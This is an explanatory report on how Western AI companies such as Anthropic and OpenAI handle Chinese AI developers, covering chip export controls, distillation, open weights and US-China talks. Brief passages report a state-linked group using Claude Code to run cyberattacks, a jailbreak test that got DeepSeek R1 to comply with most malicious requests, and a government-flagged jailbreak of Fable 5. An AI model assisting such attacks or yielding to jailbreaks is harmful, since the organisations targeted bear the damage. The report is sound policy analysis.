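# How Western AI companies differ on dealing with Chinese AI developers

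## The companies, the rivalry and the choices they face

Most frontier companies, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, are American or Chinese. Since 2023, the heads of several American frontier companies have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe if criminals or states misuse it or if people lose control of it. These executives also compete with Chinese developers, and most want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about how to deal with China. Some press the US government to tighten limits on chip sales to China. Some publish models that anyone, including Chinese developers, can download. Several have asked the American and Chinese governments to cooperate on safety, sometimes in the same document in which they ask for tighter restrictions.

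### The companies

Anthropic, a San Francisco company founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021 and led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. OpenAI, its main American competitor, is led by Sam Altman and makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, is led by Demis Hassabis and makes the Gemini models. Microsoft, which sells software and cloud computing, invested early and heavily in OpenAI and now trains its own models too. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, built its AI reputation on Llama, a family of models that outsiders could download. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer.

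On the Chinese side, DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Hangzhou hedge fund, startled American investors with its R1 model in January 2025. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the chatbot Doubao.

American companies mostly keep their best models closed and rely on large amounts of computing power, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption of cheaper, downloadable models, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). People in the field describe the gap between them as a lead, measured by how many months the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Talk of a lead easily turns into race framing, the description of AI development as a contest between countries that one side must win. President Donald Trump gave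 a clear example in September 2026, when he turned down a proposal to slow development with the words "whoever wins AI wins".

### Why chips are the main point of pressure

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months. Most come from the American company Nvidia, and very few factories can make them. For a government that wants to slow a rival's AI, chips are easier to restrict than anything else AI development needs, because they have to be manufactured and shipped, while research papers and engineers' knowledge spread easily.

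The United States has used that hold through export controls, which are government limits on selling or sending goods abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, the machines that make them and related technical support, and it widened the limits in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia responded by making weaker chips that complied with the rules. DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). When Washington also required licences for a later one, the H20, Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock.

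In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip sales. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chinese buyers can now get Nvidia's second-tier H200 under licence, but nothing better. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that they had ordered few because China is trying to build its own chips. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) had already found in September that the licensed chips were not selling.

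Until November 2026 the controls had a large gap. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The latest rule goes after this practice. It took effect on November 19, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, sets out the mechanism:

- A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives companies with headquarters or a parent company in China more than a set amount of compute. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 760 H200s provide, which is small by the standards of frontier training.
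- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, because the bureau sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on.

The rule also removed an export classification that the 2025 rule had created for the weights of some AI models. American export law therefore affects chips far more than models. The timing was partly due to a scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed International. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the Singapore company is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

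How well the controls work is disputed. One estimate puts China's computing power at a seventh of America's, and Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Yet Chinese labs have released a series of strong models since April 2026. The controls may also have had a side effect. Jin and colleagues counted how often programmers "forked" language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which means making their own copy to build on. Around major American policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The increase was sharpest around new chip controls. Jin and colleagues read this as a turn toward technology that no foreign government can switch off. The evidence rests on timing, so something else may have drawn Chinese programmers to open projects in the same weeks, but the shift fits what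 Chinese companies and planners said they wanted.

### Copying, open weights and unofficial talks

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they call it an attack when a competitor distills their models at scale, against the terms of service. American companies and agencies have accused Chinese labs of doing this, and China's commerce ministry has defended distillation as normal industry practice.

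An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training. The developer cannot take the model back or stop users from training its safeguards away. Outsiders can also make it more capable by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for particular purposes. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with versions that outsiders had fine-tuned, and found that the best of these matched or beat the originals in every size class, by the widest margin among small models. That helps a hospital or a start-up with little money. It also means that a company's tests before release do not cover the versions others will make later.

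Some contact between China and the United States takes place through unofficial talks rather than through products or governments. Diplomats use the term Track II dialogue for talks between experts who have no authority to bind their governments. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held such talks since October 2019, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Track 1.5 dialogue brings serving officials together with private participants. One such series, which began in 2023, met for the third time in Beijing in August 2026 with AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Participants say that unofficial talks build understanding and help prepare for formal ones. American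 officials are sceptical of the talks and allege that China sends spies.

### Six questions

A company has at least six separate choices to make about China, so sorting companies into hawks and doves hides too much.

| Question | An open answer | A restrictive answer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to China | Allow them, perhaps under licence | Ban them and close the gaps | The US government; companies lobby |
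| Chinese access to the company's models | Serve users in China | Block them, and Chinese-owned firms elsewhere | Mostly the company |
| Copying and open weights | Publish weights, tolerate distillation | Keep weights secret, detect and punish copying | The company; governments can add penalties |
| Contact between researchers | Meet, publish and test together | Keep staff away | Mostly the company |
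| Agreements between governments | Urge a deal on safety | Oppose one, or put it off | The two governments; companies lobby |
| Race framing | Speak of a shared danger | Speak of a contest to win | The company |

The last column matters for judging what a company says. A ban on chip sales takes a market away from Nvidia. Anthropic sells no chips, so it loses no chip revenue under a ban, which may also hold back its competitors. An AI company that blocks Chinese users does lose customers. Calling for an agreement between governments requires very little of a company until the governments reach one. Some answers also limit others. For example, a company that publishes its weights has no practical way of keeping them from Chinese users, whatever its terms of service require.

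Mostly, though, the answers can vary independently, as Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026 illustrates. Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. He wanted Washington to keep its limits on chip sales to China, which he thinks protect a democratic lead, but he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". His company also restricts access to its models in China. Anthropic is therefore restrictive on the first two questions and open on the fifth. This position can fairly be called conditional engagement, meaning support for safety talks with China on condition that the United States keeps its lead and its controls. OpenAI, too, restricts access in China, wants to protect the American lead and calls for cooperation on safety, as ABC News noted.

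### Official talks since 2024

Whether the fifth question matters in practice depends on the two governments, which have done little together on AI so far. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for a first round of talks on AI. That November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping declared that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Then the official talks stopped. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) partly explains why. The Americans wanted to discuss technical matters, while the Chinese wanted a broader conversation. Seth Center, who led the American team, complained of a "heavily 'scripted' approach" on the Chinese side. China had also often demanded looser chip controls as a condition for talking about AI at all. An adviser to the Chinese government now thinks Beijing may drop this demand because China's own labs are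 doing so well.

Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but they signed nothing on the subject. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed on May 19 that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American officials hoped for at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi's return visit, and for a joint working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate. After several delays, they got AI a place on the agenda of trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng on the weekend of September 19. China's commerce ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

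At the Washington summit of September 23 to 25, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by the end of November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their texts match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) kept to "artificial intelligence". More seriously, nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Berkowitz (2026) raised this problem immediately in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

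Before Trump and Xi's third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the dialogue there would cover the sharing of testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two leaders met for about an hour on November 19, the day the new chip rule took effect. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on one substantive point, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that American labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The American government has also adopted a form of conditional engagement. Trump and Xi expect to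 meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

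## Anthropic's case for a democratic lead

Anthropic moved slowly toward conditional engagement with China. Between October 2024 and June 2026, Amodei and his policy staff set out their views on China in essays, Senate testimony, a submission to the White House and a long policy paper. Throughout, they argued that democracies should be ahead when very powerful AI arrives, and that denying China advanced chips is the best way to keep them ahead. They first proposed isolating adversaries until those countries gave up competing, but later cautiously supported a dialogue with Beijing on safety.

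### From a coalition to a chip count

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei wrote mostly about what AI could do for medicine and for poor countries. He was less hopeful about politics, because AI is also good at propaganda and surveillance. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use military superiority as leverage and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, rather like Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology abroad. Adversaries would become increasingly isolated, until they were better off accepting the same offer. Amodei called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

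Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building uncontrollable AI, replied in *The Hopium Wars* that this strategy was bad for the United States whatever one thought of China. In such a race, he wrote, "the only winners will be machines". A government gains little from winning if it cannot control what its companies have built. Amodei worries about control too, and in his later essays he tries to answer this objection by treating a lead as a way to gain time for safety work.

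DeepSeek's R1 model led Amodei to make a more technical case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He argued that the model's low cost, which many people took as proof that chip controls had failed, was roughly what anyone should have expected. He started from scaling laws, the observation that more training compute gives steadily better results. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Better methods lower the cost of each result, so a technique that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Companies then spend the saving, and usually more, on training a smarter model, because smarter models are so valuable to them.

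Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, to be about a factor of two behind the best American models on the scaling curve. Together, these estimates implied that a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train as American models developed a year earlier. By his reckoning, V3 was on that trend at best. DeepSeek also wasn't especially short of chips. Press reports said it had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the big American labs had.

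Amodei thought that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers would struggle to hide $100 billion of trade, though they can hide $1 billion. If China got millions of chips anyway, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead militarily because of its industrial base. If China did not get them, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might make a temporary lead last by using AI to build better AI. Amodei added that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries and did not want to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

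In a footnote, Amodei predicted that the chip gap between DeepSeek and the American labs would grow greatly with the next generation of computing clusters. Anthropic now thinks the compute gap between the two countries is widening, but the American lead in models has hardly changed. In January 2025 Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months". Anyone who thinks compute decides who is ahead has to explain why the lead hasn't grown with the compute gap, and much of what Anthropic wrote in 2026 tries to do so.

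### The ownership ban and the Senate testimony

In March 2025 Anthropic again asked for tighter chip controls in its recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan. It already barred users in China from its own services, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities headquartered in China or another restricted region. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could no longer use Claude.

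Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, explained the ban to a Senate subcommittee that December in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). He said Chinese companies were setting up subsidiaries in third countries and using American models freely there. These companies remained subject to Chinese security laws, which can compel them to share data and work with the military and intelligence services. Anthropic also did not want its models to help Chinese platforms win customers worldwide. This last reason is hard to separate from commercial rivalry, but the ban cost Anthropic sales, and Chhabra knew of no other frontier company that had gone as far. He asked Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry, which would also end Anthropic's disadvantage against American competitors that still served these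 customers.

The rest of his testimony was about hardware. Chhabra conceded that China had plenty of engineers, a far larger manufacturing base and more electricity, having added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure. But it lacked advanced chips, and he called access to them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let it catch up. He urged senators to keep H200-class chips out of China, advice that the Trump administration later rejected. He was even more concerned about chipmaking machines. A country can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but with a full set of machines it can keep producing them for years. He therefore wanted allied governments to cut off tools, components and servicing as well.

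Chhabra's most concrete evidence of danger came from Anthropic's own product. In September 2025 the company detected what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations. The AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in only at the main decisions. The case supports his warning about AI in cyberattacks, but it also shows that an ownership rule does little against users who hide who they are.

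His language was race framing of the plainest sort. He spoke of American "dominance" and said that the race was "ours to lose".

### A lead as time to be careful

A month later Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize or entrench power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including by implication his own. The party came first because it combines strong AI companies with autocratic rule and a working surveillance state. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI that can watch a whole population and control armed drones would remove that limit. Amodei compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the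 missile casings.

The same essay has his fullest account of how a lead could make AI safer. Amodei thought it was impossible to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because autocracies would carry on if every company in the democracies stopped, and nobody could enforce an agreement. But he thought denying China chips and chipmaking equipment would hold it back for a few years, until it could make its own. Democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. In early 2025 he had similarly told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that the United States had to stay ahead of China to be able to take safety measures.

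Export controls can create the buffer but cannot make companies use it, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with each other however far behind China was. Amodei's solution was a common legal framework for companies in democracies, though he admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest rules Anthropic had proposed so far.

He called himself "a skeptic about most kinds of international cooperation on AI" but made an exception for biological weapons, because dictators do not want mass bioterrorism either. He also raised the idea, without fully endorsing it, that people can no longer accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. That idea is unlikely to encourage Chinese officials to negotiate.

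### The argument of May 2026

The most complete statement of the company's position is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper of May 14 that compares two possible worlds. In one, the best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and pulling away, so that China gets the equivalent of that year's breakthroughs only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are a few months behind, the Chinese military has put them to use, and cheap Chinese data centres have spread through poorer countries. Anthropic thinks that American policy in 2026 will largely decide between them. Its reasoning runs as follows:

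1. Compute decides capability. Most past gains in AI came from using more of it, and researchers also need it to run the experiments that lead to better methods.
2. China cannot make enough good chips, and will not be able to for years, because it lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines and cannot produce high-bandwidth memory at scale.
3. Chinese labs have stayed close anyway, by smuggling chips, renting them in data centres abroad and distilling American models.
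4. If the United States and its allies close these gaps, they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.
5. A lead of that size would keep the best tools of repression and war from the Chinese government, relieve the pressure on American companies to cut corners on safety, and give Washington a stronger hand in talks with Beijing.

Anthropic supports the opening claim partly by citing Chinese executives. Several have named the shortage of compute as their main constraint, and one at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". These executives have an obvious reason to want more chips, but they also know best what their companies lack.

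There is also specific evidence of evasion. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia, a practice that was legal at the time and that the November 2026 rule targets. Anthropic also accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models for distillation.

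Distillation lets a lab with fewer chips stay close to one with more, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that compute decides everything. Anthropic replies that distillation also requires a minimum amount of compute, so tighter chip controls would hamper it too. This is plausible, but Anthropic does not say how high the minimum is or whether Chinese labs are near it.

A larger weakness is that the argument fits almost any result. Anthropic credits the controls when Chinese labs fall short and blames the loopholes when they keep up. Both explanations may be correct. The November rule allows a better test because it closes one of the three routes on a known date. If the rule works and compute matters as much as Anthropic thinks, the lead should widen during 2027.

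A democratic lead would probably do most for people outside China, because the Chinese government already uses AI to censor speech and track people in Xinjiang, as Anthropic points out, and would keep the models and chips it has. Amodei had written in January that AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome within China". The military benefit is easier to see. In April, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected partners. It helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

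By this time Anthropic had dropped some of the race framing. It wrote that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and instead described an "ongoing contest for advantage". The change was limited, because one side has to come out ahead in both descriptions.

### Checking the numbers

Anthropic claims that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, citing an analysis of the two companies' product plans. Chris McGuire published the same percentages at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. These forecasts count only new chips from Nvidia and Huawei. Including Google's and Amazon's chips would increase the American advantage, while including chips from other Chinese chipmakers and the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle would reduce it.

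That is why a ratio of 25 to 1 in production can shrink to 11 to 1 in access. The 11-fold advantage comes from a study that Anthropic does not name in its text, and it depends on the United States tightening its controls, so it does not describe the present. The earlier estimate that China has a seventh of America's computing power is closer to the current position, though the two may not count the same things. Chhabra's figures from December are harder to reconcile with these estimates. He said that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and that production was probably a hundred times larger, which together would make the American advantage about 400 to 1. All the estimates put the United States far ahead in compute, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on what one counts.

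The range of 12 to 24 months is the most important part of the argument and the least supported. Anthropic doesn't calculate how an 11-fold advantage in compute, or any other advantage, would produce a lead of that length, and says only that such a lead "may be possible".

Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published results of safety evaluations, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. These figures do not show how much testing the labs do, because a lab can run tests without publishing the results. Chhabra allowed for this when he wrote that Chinese labs do not usually publish evaluations "to the extent they are being conducted at all". Secrecy is still a real failing, since outsiders cannot check unpublished work.

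Anthropic cites a test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, ran the test using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. The 94% figure therefore reflects how the model responded to one known attack, not how often it would comply with malicious requests put plainly. R1-0528 was also a year old by the time Anthropic cited the figure. Anthropic adds a newer independent assessment, from April 2026, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse dangerous weapons-related requests far more often than American frontier models did. Given both results, the difference in safeguards looks real.

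### What Anthropic offers China

The May paper offers China very little. Anthropic supports safety dialogue with "AI experts in China, when possible", and thinks both countries have an interest in identifying shared dangers. It says it respects the Chinese people and hopes for peaceful relations. But it does not propose relaxing any chip controls in return for anything China might do, and it accepts no limits on what American companies build. In the scenario it hopes for, American models keep improving quickly and the lead keeps growing. In January, the idea was that democracies would use their lead to proceed more cautiously. The May paper makes only the weaker claim that companies under less pressure are less likely to rush.

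Anthropic does not name a forum for the talks or any topics beyond "a range of risks". It does not say whether Chinese officials would take part or only researchers, or how either side could check that the other was keeping a promise. It also does not say how large a lead would be enough, or what would allow the controls to end. Anthropic claims that talks go best when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage", but it gives no example from past negotiations to support this. A weaker party may make concessions, but it may also put off talking until it has caught up.

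In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei set out rules for the coalition he had described in 2024. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety testing, defend each other against hostile AI and share its economic benefits. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. Countries that were "less naturally aligned" could join later if they met these standards, and ideally the whole world would. China could in principle join, but it would have to give up a system of surveillance on which its government relies, and Amodei plans to contain and outcompete any government that refuses. He also asked Congress to pass two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tighter controls.

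The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* accepts Amodei's account of the scale of the problem but not his answer. The institute argues that because AI's dangers fall on everyone, a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition should have the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems, with the United Nations involved. It would borrow verification methods from arms control, which rivals developed when they trusted each other very little. Amodei would start with democracies because they can agree quickly, but a body made up only of democracies would have no authority over China, the other country building frontier AI.

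Amodei moved further in September 2026, when he wrote that pacing would need China's cooperation. He had been much more sceptical in January, but he still supported the chip controls.

### Objections from people who share some of the worry

The most detailed criticism of the May paper came two weeks later from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026) disputes seven of the paper's assumptions, starting with its timetable. Ding noted that Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and that the date was now 2028, and he suggested that it would keep slipping.

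The argument behind the joke is weak, because Anthropic named 2028 as a year by which such AI would have arrived, which does not contradict the earlier forecast. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies, four years after models had struggled to write a coherent line. One of Ding's readers complained that he had not taken the chance of very rapid improvement seriously.

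Ding's argument is stronger on how quickly AI would spread once a model exists. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that economies and armies took decades to absorb them. Electricity, for example, changed armies slowly, and mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He doubts that China would be quicker than the United States, since Chinese companies use cloud computing at half the American rate despite having strong domestic suppliers. If AI takes ten years or more to alter national power, the case for chip controls is weaker. A lead of 12 to 24 months would matter much less, and the controls' drawbacks would matter more, because China would have time to build its own chip industry and arrange its supply chains to avoid future controls. Anthropic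 could answer that Mythos began fixing Firefox's bugs within weeks, and that software may well spread faster than electric motors did. But the Firefox work involved one company using one tool, and reorganising an army around AI is a much bigger job.

Ding also doubts that a large lead makes AI safer. He cites a mathematical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding competitors always increases the danger when capability is low but can reduce it when capability is high. This result bears only indirectly on Anthropic's claim, which is about the distance between competitors rather than their number. Ding's stronger point is that tighter chip controls make cooperation harder, and may do particular damage if governments one day want to verify an agreement through mechanisms built into the chips. China would have to trust American hardware, or let inspectors near its own, after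 years of the United States using chips as a weapon against it. Ding grants that the controls might still be justified, but objects that Anthropic never mentions this drawback.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, shares more of Anthropic's outlook. His review *On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026) supports the chip controls but not Amodei's adversarial framing of them. A government can withhold chips to allow more time for safety work, tell the other side so, and say what would end the restriction, without describing the other side's political system as the main threat to humanity. Describing it that way makes a later agreement harder to win support for in both capitals.

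Amodei does not seem to have replied to Mowshowitz directly. The closest thing to an answer is the distinction, found in all these documents, between the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese people. Amodei wrote in January that he was not singling out China "out of animus". Chhabra called the rivalry a contest between systems of government, not peoples. This distinction may reassure Chinese researchers, some of whom work in American labs, but it does not answer Mowshowitz's objection, because any agreement on AI would have to be with the government that the party runs.

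### The export directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government applied export controls to Anthropic itself. On June 12, just after releasing Claude Fable 5 to the general public, the company received a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying, but kept its other models online. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, described the directive as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

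The government and Anthropic gave different reasons for the directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic thought that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It wrote that recalling every model with a flaw of this size would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

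David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave a different account in a post the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026) reports his claim that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that officials had then issued the order "reluctantly". Sacks said they wanted to lift the order as soon as Anthropic had patched the flaw. The article also mentions a report that a Chinese group had gained access to the model. The government never published the order or its evidence, so outsiders could not tell which account was more accurate.

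Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the directive's likely legal basis. Under this law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never to bar every foreigner from a product that was previously under no export control. Some observers suspected that officials were singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February.

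Anthropic had not asked for such a directive, but it had asked for measures that resembled parts of it. Chhabra had urged the government to consider restricting Chinese-owned companies' access to frontier models across the industry. In his June essay, Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, after independent testing and with protection against political favouritism. The directive came with neither safeguard, and it treated customers in London or Tokyo the same as customers in Beijing. It gave companies in allied countries reason to wonder how far they could rely on American AI, which is awkward for a strategy built on sharing that AI within a coalition of democracies.

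The shutdown lasted a little over two weeks. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day, according to a notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

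## OpenAI's moves between rivalry and a US–China agreement

OpenAI's policy on China is close to Anthropic's. Anthropic explained its policy in long essays, while OpenAI has given its views piecemeal, and some of those views look contradictory. In 2023 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, asked Chinese researchers to help make AI safe. In 2025 the company asked the White House to ban some Chinese technology. In September 2026 Altman said that Trump and Xi would win the Nobel Peace Prize if they reached an agreement on AI.

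### Beijing and Washington, 2023–2024

On June 10, 2023, Altman spoke by video link to the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute. He said China had some of the best AI talent in the world. He also said that aligning advanced AI, which means getting it to reliably do what people intend, would need the best minds from everywhere, and that he hoped Chinese researchers would contribute a great deal.

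This matched OpenAI's public position that spring. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a May 2023 post, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also raised the idea of an agreed limit on how much frontier AI could improve each year, and a scheme like this could hardly work without China's participation.

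OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT in China, but many Chinese developers used its models through its API, which lets other software send requests to a model. In June 2024 the company emailed them to say it would block this access from July 9. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies quickly offered deals to developers who needed a new supplier. OpenAI gave no detailed reason, and Microsoft kept selling access to the same models to business customers in China through its cloud service, Azure. The block is therefore weak evidence of a new attitude, since legal caution or worry about copying would explain it equally well. The block was also incomplete. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably run from China, whose users got ChatGPT's help with a tool for monitoring anti-Chinese protests in the West.

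Two weeks after the block took effect, Altman published an article in The Washington Post, *Who will control the future of AI?* He argued that the only alternative to AI led by the United States and its allies, which would spread the benefits widely, was authoritarian AI, which governments would use to entrench their power. He asked for better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, and clear rules on what American companies could export. The article framed AI development as a race, and many readers thought it broke with what he had said in Beijing.

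The article's fourth request, however, was for new international norms for AI safety, which Altman wrote would require the United States to engage with China and keep up a dialogue. He mentioned the atomic energy agency again and suggested, as an alternative, that governments link the AI safety institutes that Britain, Japan and others were setting up. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal uses the same idea.

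### The March 2025 submission

OpenAI sent the White House its recommendations for the AI Action Plan less than two months after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors. OpenAI wrote that America was competing with a Chinese Communist Party "determined to become the global leader by 2030". It judged R1 at best equal to several American models and thought the release mattered mainly because it showed where the competition stood. It compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the telecoms and chip company that Washington treats as a security threat, and warned against building critical infrastructure on DeepSeek's models.

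*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared the big companies' submissions. OpenAI suggested a global ban on Huawei's chips and on Chinese "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". As worded, the ban would not cover a Chinese model without these faults, but most readers took the passage to mean DeepSeek, which OpenAI had also accused of distilling its models. The privacy argument is strong against DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China. It is much weaker against the open weights, because a company that runs them on its own servers sends nothing to anyone, though other dangers remain, such as hidden flaws in the model. But a ban would also have removed a cheap competitor, since DeepSeek was giving away something close to what OpenAI sold.

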